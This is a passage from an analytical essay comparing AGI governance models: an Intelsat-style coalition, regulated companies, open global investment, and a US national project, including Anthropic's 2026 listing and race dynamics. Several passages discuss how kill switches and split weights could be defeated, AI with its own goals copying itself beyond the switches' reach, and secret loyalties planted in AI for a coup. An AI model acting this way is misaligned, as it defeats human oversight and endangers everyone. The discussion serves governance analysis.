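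Rivals were also less dangerous to Intelsat than they would be to an AGI project. The United States used its near-monopoly on launching satellites in the West to protect Intelsat. According to a US State Department record, an American official said in talks with a European minister that the United States could not promise in advance to launch satellites that Intelsat had ruled against. The Soviet Union started a competing network anyway, and Europe developed its own rockets. These rivals took business from Intelsat, whereas a rival that built an unsafe superintelligence could harm everyone.

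Finally, Intelsat's satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries, so a government that seized the whole network would still have needed foreign cooperation to make a call. An AGI project might lack this safeguard, because a government that seized it might be able to use it without anyone else's help.

### Restricting only the most dangerous AI

Intelsat also let the American government choose between technologies. The telephone company AT&T was planning satellites in lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. The government wanted to reach poorer countries too, so it pushed for satellites that stay above one point on the equator.

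In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes that an international AGI project have a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at AI that could automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He argues that banning all frontier training outside the project would stop the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous.

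He considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying because it could set off an intelligence explosion. Companies could keep building and selling other kinds of AI. To encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, governments would offer grants, prizes and promises to buy future products. This could include systems that forecast events, analyse policies or find agreements that benefit both sides. The United States might even gain if a rival had a system that could find such agreements.

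The project could require companies to get permission for every large training run, or it could just outlaw certain AI abilities. MacAskill thinks requiring permission is more restrictive but less risky. Either way, the rules would apply to only a handful of companies, so the project could test models repeatedly during training and place its own supervisors inside the companies.

A reader of the article doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. MacAskill replied, in effect, that laws against financial fraud work without a precise definition of fraud. But fraud usually involves deception, and a company could cross this line by improving an ordinary product. AI research consists largely of programming, designing experiments and interpreting results, and customers pay for all three. A strict rule would ban some of the most valuable AI products, while a loose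 one would permit much of what an intelligence explosion requires.

MacAskill notes that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. Better algorithms would also make the size limit obsolete. In one scenario in his proposal, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Outsiders who obtained those algorithms could match an earlier run of 10²⁷ operations with one of 10²². About 300 H100 chips could complete the smaller run in a day, if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The draft treaty lets the project change the limit, but inspectors could not watch every group of 300 chips.

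The narrower ban still gives countries outside the project more to gain from accepting the rules than a complete ban would. But it does little to limit concentration of power, since the project would keep the most important ability for itself.

### Would the safeguards survive an explosion?

Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model in 2025 but left open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill tries to answer this with kill switches and split weights.

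The United States could seize the half of the data centres on its own territory, and its allies could not stop it by force. But the seizure would help it only if the data centres were still useful afterwards.

MacAskill suggests encrypting the weights and splitting the decryption key among the founders with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. One point is compatible with any key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. If each of the nine founders holds one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, any six can recover the key, but five learn nothing about it.

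This protects a stored copy, but a data centre has to decrypt the weights and load them onto its chips to use the model. During an intelligence explosion, the project would be running thousands of AI researchers day and night, so anyone who seized the building would find the model already running. Chips that never release decrypted weights would help, but the people who seized the building could attack the chips, perhaps with advice from other AI systems.

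They might not need the weights if the contractor's staff cooperated. If the original training took three months on all the project's chips, repeating it on the American half would take six months, or less if the algorithms had improved since.

The allies could also respond to a seizure. Six of the eight are enough to recover the key, so they could run the same model on their own half of the chips. This could deter a seizure, but American negotiators would probably notice that it also lets six allies take the AI without American consent, even though the voting rules give the United States a veto over releasing the weights.

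Kill switches are meant to cover the model while it is running. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could shut everything down or several would have to act together. If one is enough, any of the nine leaders could stop the project by mistake or under pressure from an enemy. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If several have to act, mistakes are rarer, but a government planning a seizure could prevent a shutdown by misleading or intimidating fewer leaders.

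MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. He mentions an alternative from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be easier to accept, but the allies could shrink the project but not stop it unless they also owned chips on American soil and could still reach them.

A host could also cut the connection before anyone sent the signal. The founders could guard against this by designing the chips to stop unless they regularly receive new codes from abroad. A host that cut the connection would then have to modify the chips to keep them running, which would take time.

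More capable AI would shorten that time. Secret sharing itself would hold, because five shares contain no information about the key, so even a superintelligence couldn't work it out from them. The chips, software and people around it are much easier targets. By late 2026, AI models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A government with far better AI than its allies could use it to search the switches for flaws, hide its preparations or persuade foreign leaders that nothing was wrong. If the AI had its own goals, it could do the same for itself, or copy itself to computers that the switches don't control.

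The switches therefore work only until someone is able to disable them, and the allies might not know when someone has gained that ability. If the takeoff lasted years, the allies could test the switches, investigate suspicious behaviour and demand repairs, but a takeoff lasting months might leave a prime minister only a few days to decide whether to destroy the most valuable project in the world, on weak evidence and against the wishes of a much stronger ally.

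A safeguard inside the AI could last longer. The draft treaty would require an AI that isn't loyal to any one country or person, and such an AI might refuse to work for a government that had seized it. The allies' own engineers would have to examine the training data and test the model for hidden loyalties before it became too capable to test reliably. The allies would also have to keep the weights away from the host, which could otherwise retrain the AI to obey it.

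## The argument for regulated companies

A coalition project would turn the leading Western AI companies from competitors into contractors for a single developer. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably be bad, because it would concentrate power. Nick Bostrom separately argues that if anyone in the world can buy shares in the companies, they will spread profits and influence more widely than one country's government would, and can do so under existing laws.

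Hadshar also co-wrote the later note on world government, which favors a coalition. But that note is about who should run the first AGI project if the project is going to end up in charge of the world, while the earlier one compares a single Western project with several. Someone could accept both and still prefer companies, as long as there is a way to keep any one company from ending up in charge.

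### What a merger would remove

AI companies have both the expertise to notice when a rival is doing something wrong and a commercial reason to say so. A single project would have fewer such critics. It would also be under less pressure to show customers that its AI serves them and not its developer.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about a coup. Someone inside the project could give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it would behave normally until it could help one person or group take power. They think this would be easier to hide if no other Western developer had the skill to find it. A single project could also keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them.

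However, rivals can only test what a company sells. In a software intelligence explosion, the most important systems would do AI research inside the company, which might earn more by keeping them than by renting them out. Competition would then do little to expose secret loyalties in these systems.

A merger would also reduce the public's access to advanced AI. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products to more people, sooner and at lower prices. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of products well beyond chatbots. Future systems could let people shape their own lives more than anyone has before, and people without them would have much less power relative to the project.

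But having several companies doesn't guarantee access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns that a handful of private companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and what research is allowed. Governments can restrict access too, as the Trump administration did when it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

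The last problem is that a single project would probably be closer to the government. A president has limited attention, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will work with the White House. The project would gain some of the state's resources, and both would lose some independence. With several companies, a president who wanted to use AGI to stay in power would still need only one willing company, but the others would have similar AI and could help Congress, the courts or the public resist.

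A well-designed single project could avoid some of this. The law could require it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and forbid it from lobbying, buying advertising or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. But a company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good products, whatever the rules are.

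### What would change their minds

Hadshar and Davidson are not very confident in any of this. Their overall view is that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, and that it is probably bad is only their best guess. Forethought lists the main ways in which that guess could be wrong:

- Governments might be able to protect one project from theft, but not several.
- Regulation might fail to stop Western companies from racing each other at the expense of safety.
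- China might not speed up much in response to a merger, so the American lead would grow.
- Someone might find a robust way for a single project to sell advanced AI and prevent coups.
- AI takeover, or the spread of technologies that could end the world, might be a bigger danger than concentrated power.
- A really good single project might turn out to be achievable, or the achievable ways of having several might be bad.
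- A merger might be inevitable.

Many people who worry about AI will disagree with Hadshar and Davidson on the fifth of these. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 8% should oppose the merger, since it would cut that risk by only 0.8 points, while someone who puts it at 40% should support the merger for a cut of 4 points, even if the two agreed about everything else.

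They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A good version of either a single project or several regulated ones depends heavily on a competent government, since the same officials would manage the single project or regulate the separate ones. So the fact that governments are often incompetent isn't enough to argue against a merger.

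People often argue that an AGI monopoly is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also works against monopolies, and a government that wants AGI for national security can buy it from contractors, as it does with weapons. Hadshar and Davidson take more seriously the possibility that the leading company automates its research and leaves everyone else behind.

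### Keeping the front-runner within reach

They suggest three measures to prevent a decisive strategic advantage. Outsiders would oversee how the leading company trains and uses its AI, so that it can't seek influence illegitimately. The company would also have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell other AGI developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best.

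Under the third measure, buyers would be fewer months behind as progress accelerated during an explosion. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that pace they would be about a year behind. If growth sped up to tenfold a month, they would be only a month behind. A lead of a fixed number of months would instead become more valuable as progress accelerated.

As stated, though, the rule covers only models that exist. If the company increased effective compute a hundredfold from one model to the next, the best model it was required to sell would have a hundredth of the newest model's effective compute, rather than a tenth. Regulators could fix this by requiring the company to train a model at the threshold. Checking the company's figures would be harder, because effective compute depends on the efficiency of its secret algorithms. The company could reduce what it was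 required to sell by understating the efficiency of its latest algorithms.

Buyers would also need enough chips to use the weights. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips and a somewhat worse model would do much less research, so it might keep falling behind between sales.

Cheap access has a different weakness, because the company can withdraw it. Customers who rely on the leader's servers could lose the AI when they most need it to resist the leader. A company can't take back weights it has sold, but it also can't stop the buyer from misusing them or losing them to a thief. Selling weights therefore protects better against a dominant company, but it is also more dangerous if near-frontier models can help people build weapons.

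Hadshar and Davidson think measures like these could make the risk of a decisive advantage very low if governments implemented them well, although the leading project would still be hugely powerful. They don't give a calculation to support this. Their claim seems plausible if takeoff lasts years and the rules are already in force when it starts. It is less plausible if officials start drafting the rules after one company has automated its research, because by then the company might be able to delay them until takeoff is over.

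If the measures did work, rivals with nearly the same AI could restrain the first project before it became a world government, which would remove a premise of the argument for a coalition.

### Does the argument apply to a coalition?

Hadshar and Davidson mostly have an American project in mind when they discuss a merger, and they don't assess a coalition separately. Some of their objections apply fully to a coalition too. It would have no Western competitor to expose its abuses, and only its own rules would require it to sell its best AI.

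Hadshar and Davidson's objection about closeness to one government is much weaker against a coalition. In MacAskill's design, several other governments would have a say in major decisions, and their engineers could look for secret loyalties. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would actually stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances. MacAskill's answer is kill switches and split weights. They did not have this proposal to consider in 2024, and these safeguards might not survive a fast takeoff.

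Advocates of a coalition haven't directly compared it with regulated companies either. In Forethought's note on what an international project should look like, MacAskill names regulated private enterprise as one of the main alternatives. But according to Forethought's summary of the series, his main argument for his design is that it is unusually feasible for an international project and much less likely to lead to catastrophe than a US-only project. An international project could be safer than a national one and still be worse than several regulated companies.

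In its note on world government, Forethought prefers a government-led project to a private one, but it is describing a world where competition has already failed and the other companies don't protect anyone.

The choice between companies and a coalition therefore depends partly on how likely competition is to survive an intelligence explosion. Competition probably survives if there is no explosion, and a merger would then give up its benefits for little in return. After an explosion, competition may survive only with the help of measures that no one has tried on a company with AGI. An explosion would therefore usually strengthen the case for a coalition over companies, though not necessarily enough to make it the better choice.

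Other arrangements fall in between. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that does only the basic training and safety tests, then has to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could train their own models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. MacAskill's proposal to give a coalition a monopoly on only the most dangerous training has a similar aim.

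### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025) makes the second argument for companies in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposes that one or more companies build AGI, that people and institutions worldwide be able to buy their shares, and that a government set the safety rules. He considers it an advantage that this is close to what happens already, because it could start immediately, and AI companies and their investors would have less reason to fight it than to fight a government takeover.

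He illustrates it with an imaginary American firm called AGI Corp. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments all buy its shares, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. The company might offer those with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity own a significant portion of the company. The American government can forbid unsafe products or halt development, but promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

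Bostrom expects wide ownership to make these promises more credible. Politicians, business families and foreign governments that own shares would lose money if the government broke its promises. Rivals such as China could share in the profits of an American success, which would give them an alternative to racing or sabotage. He doesn't think this would persuade them to give up their own AI projects today, but it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

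He also thinks people can rely on property law more than on an institution invented for AGI. Some historical evidence supports this. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that their countries would continue cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended this cooperation in 1946. By contrast, the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. But compensation only replaces money, so a foreign shareholder who receives a fair price for shares in a company about to dominate the world still loses any influence over what it does.

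Critics have objected that the plan would make founders and early investors enormously rich for taking risks with everyone else's lives. Bostrom answers that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, as long as the rates didn't come close to confiscation. Critics have also pointed out that property rights are weaker in China. Bostrom accepts that this makes the model less likely to be adopted there, but thinks it would still be better than the likely Chinese alternatives.

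### How equal would it be?

Bostrom disputes the assumption that a government project would be fairer than his proposal. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He compares the two approaches using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

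The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve that shows the share of the total owned by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on up to everyone. For a national project in which Americans have equal stakes and foreigners have none, the curve stays at zero for the 95.8% of people who are foreigners and then rises in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has an area of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

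The figure for wealth in general is about 0.89. Bostrom guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for stocks, because their ownership is somewhat more concentrated. He therefore concludes that open investment would be more equal than a national project.

Bostrom doesn't calculate a Gini coefficient for a coalition, but his method can be applied to one. The nine founding members in MacAskill's design have about 760 million people, or 9.4% of the world's population. If all of these people had equal stakes, the Gini coefficient would be 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range for stocks. If their stakes instead matched their countries' equity, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight combined, it would be 0.94. Both figures leave out the equity that the coalition would reserve for or sell to others. Including it would probably lower them.

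| Who has a stake in the project | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the world, equally | 0 |
| Shareholders, if AGI stock is spread like other stock | 0.90–0.92 |
| Citizens of the nine founders, equally | 0.91 |
| Citizens of the nine founders, following the founders' equity | 0.94 |
| American citizens, equally | 0.96 |

So on Bostrom's own measure, open investment is more equal than a national project, but it has little or no advantage over a coalition.

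The stock figure is also uncertain. It is an estimate for all stocks, based on the richest 1% of Americans owning 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of wealth. Shares in a young AI company are probably more concentrated, because founders and early investors own so many of them.

More importantly, the Gini coefficient measures how evenly people share something, while control of a company is often all or nothing. Someone with 51% of the votes can win every ordinary vote, however the other 49% are cast. The coefficient also doesn't depend on who the owners are. In a democratic national project, a poor American has the same vote as a billionaire. Under open investment, rich people from any country can have a stake, but poor people can afford almost none unless a government or charity buys shares for them.

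Bostrom replies that it is optimistic to assume that all Americans would have equal influence over a national project. He also points out that governments would tax the profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares, and that if several companies competed, part of the profit would go to customers as lower prices. Taxes and lower prices are good reasons to expect the benefits to spread, but they don't give the people who benefit any say in how a company uses AGI.

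### The Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom argues that a company would need less public money than a new Manhattan Project and would be more open to scrutiny. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the original project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Open investment would also create what Bostrom calls a dual veto, since both the company and its government would have to agree to go ahead, whereas a national project needs only the government's agreement.

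The dual veto is an advantage over a national project, but a coalition like MacAskill's would have more vetoes, because groups of smaller founders could also block major decisions.

Bostrom's objections to a CERN for AGI are mostly practical. The project would take a long time to set up and need a lot of public money, and secrets would be hard to keep with staff from so many countries. It also would not by itself stop companies and governments from running competing projects. Countries would have to ban AGI development everywhere else to do that, and he doubts that they have the political will. He concedes that such a project might be fairer, and that the great powers might prefer it to an American one.

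He objects least to Intelsat, which was also partly a business. The main difference is that private individuals and companies could invest directly in an AGI company. He compares this to multinational firms bringing in prominent local families as investors when they build something expensive in a country with unreliable courts. MacAskill's later design uses part of this idea, since his coalition would sell some of its equity to companies and individuals.

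Bostrom also sees two reasons why other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI. People might consider a joint project of governments more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and an American company would pay most of its taxes to the United States. A third reason, which he doesn't mention, is that small countries could negotiate for more influence than their investment would give them. In the original Intelsat, the United States needed allies for important decisions even with 61% of the votes, while a shareholder with 61% of a normal company wouldn't.

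### When regulation is too slow

Bostrom thinks that in a fast takeoff, a system that relies entirely on ordinary regulation couldn't keep up. Rules take time to write and approve, and many of the decisions would be technical judgement calls in new situations. He compares this to a war, in which the government can't direct the fighting by issuing regulations and has to trust commanders in the field. The faster AI progresses, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of a few people in key positions.

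He therefore suggests the company and the government might have to work together unusually closely. The company could meet regularly with a task force of experts and senior officials, perhaps including the president when the stakes are high. The government could also place its own people inside the company, create a board to monitor it continuously, or become a partner in it.

This would bring back much of what Hadshar and Davidson hoped to avoid by keeping the companies separate. They want AI developers to be independent of the government, but the faster the takeoff, the less independent Bostrom's companies can safely be. A president and a few experts might be able to follow one company day to day, but probably not five. They would be tempted to choose a favourite or merge the companies, and the result would be close to a national project.

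A coalition would probably decide even more slowly, so it too would have to let executives make most of the urgent decisions. The three arrangements differ in who can replace those executives if they decide badly: the member governments in a coalition, one government in a national project, and the board and whoever elects it in a company.

### Did the 2026 listings spread control?

When Bostrom wrote his paper in 2025, people could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but Anthropic and OpenAI were private. He listed several reasons an AI company might want to stay private, including the risks of revealing secrets to competitors and losing control to impatient investors. The main reason to go public was to raise more money than private investors could provide.

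Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies that the sale covered only about 5% of it. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not decided at the time when to go ahead, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

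Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). People in nine European countries could take part, but *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that European and Swiss retail investors ended up with 9.7 million shares, about 1% of the offering, out of a possible 80 million. It isn't clear whether few people wanted the shares or the banks gave them to others.

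These investors received very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders jointly own one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Another special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of the board. Vonk counts four of the seven seats for the trust and three for the founders. Public shareholders can vote, but the company warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

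*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offering price, the seven founders together own roughly 9% of the company. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

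By Bostrom's method, this does little to spread influence. If seven founders have 50.1% of the votes and the other 49.9% are spread as widely as stocks in general, the Gini coefficient for votes is about 0.95 to 0.96, almost the same as his figure for an American national project. In reality, the founders' majority lets them win every ordinary vote on which they agree.

So the listing moved Anthropic closer to Bostrom's model in who can share the profits, but hardly at all in who has control. He did suggest special share classes as a way to let founders keep control after a listing, but he also said that votes should ideally be widely distributed. The trust partly makes up for the concentrated control, since trustees without a financial stake may be better placed than shareholders to put safety ahead of profit. However, the trust is also a small group, and the public doesn't elect its members.

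The listing also suggests that shareholders would struggle to restrain a company during an intelligence explosion. According to Vonk, Anthropic received about $78.8 billion from the offering after costs and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. It raised this money without giving the public a decisive vote, even though it still needed outside money for chips. A company whose AI could earn or build whatever it needed would have even less reason to make concessions. Shareholders could sell their shares, but a lower share price matters little to a company that doesn't need to raise more money. They could also sue, but they would depend on a government to enforce the judgment.

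Giving shareholders little power also has an advantage, since investors who want quick profits might push a company to go faster. In a letter published with the prospectus, Anthropic's founders keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if competitors gain from it. Under this structure, shareholders can neither prevent nor force a slowdown.

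## The argument for a national project, and its effect on racing

In Bostrom's account, companies become less independent of the government as AI progresses faster, and some writers conclude that a government should run AGI development from the start. They think one government could decide faster than several, keep secrets better than a company, and answer to voters. They also tend to expect a race to superintelligence and want their own country to win it. Critics reply that trying to win would cause several of the disasters that a country hopes to avoid by winning.

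### Why one government might go ahead alone

Shulman and Armstrong described the logic of such a race in 2011. Military uses of AI such as drones don't greatly upset the balance between major powers, because a country that is slightly behind can still use nuclear weapons to deter attacks. An intelligence explosion could upset that balance, because it would speed up the development of every kind of weapon. A rival a few months behind might then be many technological generations behind. Shulman and Armstrong think the leader is much more likely to be able to safely disarm a nuclear power with a lead of many generations than with a lead of one.

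The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Years passed between tests even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. If AI progress were fast enough, the leader could keep its monopoly with a much shorter lead.

Shulman and Armstrong did not conclude that countries should race. They saw safety as a collective action problem, since everyone would share the risk of an accident but the winner would keep most of the benefits. The countries that worried least about accidents would also be more likely to take the lead.

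Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for a US government project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares letting a start-up build superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner favors a national project partly because he expects a government to make critical decisions better than start-ups would, though he isn't confident it would make them well. Suppose tests of whether an AI is aligned give ambiguous results, while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model and started its own intelligence explosion. Someone would have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner compares such decisions to fighting a war.

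He also argues that governments have better-tested restraints. The US military could already seize power, but courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. The special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". To avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, he proposes that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

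Finally, a government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, and guard the data centres. It could merge the leading companies and pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power stations.

Most of this favours governments over companies, but doesn't favour one government over several. In MacAskill's design for a coalition, the United States could apparently order the three-month delay by itself, as an everyday decision. A national project would be faster mainly on major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. That could matter a lot if a new model were the only defence against an attack and the president had to wait for five allies to agree. But foreigners can't vote for the president, and democratic institutions are untested against this much power.

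Aschenbrenner also wants to involve allies, and suggests something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear efforts and promised not to use the weapons against others without each other's consent. He expects allies to provide "helpful checks and balances" but doesn't say what they could veto. His proposal could therefore be either a national project with foreign help or a coalition.

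### What the US government has done since

Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The following July, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites both as examples of growing political support for a race.

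The official language has since become stronger. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it. However, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the government's use of the term includes ordinary AI.

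Federal AI spending looks less like a Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, involves 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects. The mission aims to use AI to speed up science, not to build AGI. The sum is about a sixteenth of what Anthropic raised in its IPO.

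In October, Trump chose four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director. The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups but has no budget or statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk also signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. The accord has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

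Aschenbrenner did not expect a literal nationalisation. He thought companies might agree more or less voluntarily to merge, much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. The accord and the reported pause in cryptography research could be early steps toward such a merger. But the government has been unable to get every company to sign even a one-page accord, so it is still far from merging them.

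### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions behind a race and argue that they make racing a bad idea. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

For one country to gain such an advantage, its AI would have to improve extremely fast. If improvement were gradual, rivals could use their own projects to keep up, or see that they were losing and intervene. But developers are also most likely to lose control of AI when it improves very fast. Methods for controlling one model might fail on a far more capable one, and there would be almost no time to invent new methods. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its own country if it escaped control.

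This undermines the idea that a country could win quickly and deal with the dangers afterwards. But it doesn't prove that holding back is better, since a rival's intelligence explosion would be dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that wants to survive would then go ahead, unless holding back would lower the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

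Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is possible because the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. In their made-up example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so the countries would need very little trust. But this depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9.5 instead of 2, *q* would have to be above 67%. At 10 or more, racing would always be at least as good as holding back.

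Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with less favourable payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other country does. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country with AGI might not be able to dominate others.

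The first change also reflects dangers other than misaligned AI. They list misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that society can't absorb, and people gradually handing power to machines. Faster progress on alignment would not be enough to prevent these. A race could also slow alignment research, because if development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

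The second change reflects doubts about whether a small lead is enough. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can also catch up by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs. An intelligence explosion might still create a large gap, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, and therefore its advantage.

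With the new payoffs, a government gains no more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. However, racing is still better than restraint if the rival races, so a government that treats its rival's choice as fixed has no reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on their further claim that racing can cause the rival to race.

In 2025 they thought no AGI race was under way. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their model weights. They also cite a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or visible investment that it was racing to AGI. The American government has since declared a race, which could persuade China to start racing, regardless of how much the United States spends.

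### What rivals might do to stop the winner

Katzke and Futerman think a national project would face a dilemma over spying. If rivals can steal its work, they can keep up, but if they can't, they may attack the project before it finishes. A rival might start with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war small. It would probably consider such an attack reckless normally, but it might prefer a limited war to being permanently at another country's mercy.

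They see three ways to avoid this risk, and a problem with each. Rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Or rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to take time over safety. They mention a war game about AI races in which countries regularly went to war when they fell behind.

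Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that major powers prevent a race by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Under their plan, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, this threat would deter everyone from trying to build it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this threat might buy time but doubt it could last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let countries build dangerous AI without large data centres to target. The threat could also lead to war. If a project defended itself well against hackers and spies, only missiles could stop it, and a country might fire them at a data centre it had wrongly identified. The threat also works only if leaders on all sides already believe in it.

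In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another part of his series, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the technology that let the American-led coalition defeat Iraq in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

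He therefore considers an early treaty unrealistic. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by cheating. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a country that secretly broke it could overpower everyone who obeyed. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rational government would not want to break the ban, because it would know how dangerous winning could be. That seems too optimistic, since a government could agree about the general danger and still overestimate its own ability to control AI.

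Aschenbrenner instead wants the United States to build a large enough lead that it can slow down when necessary. A project with a two-month lead would have no time for caution, whereas one with a two-year lead could delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its AI safer. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on China's own AI.

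Aschenbrenner would make his offer at a bad time, when rivals have the strongest reason to attack because they can see that they will lose but can still prevent it. He hopes the offer would discourage a last attempt at sabotage, but China would have as much reason to doubt this promise as outsiders would to doubt one from a coalition.

### A model of how racing reduces safety

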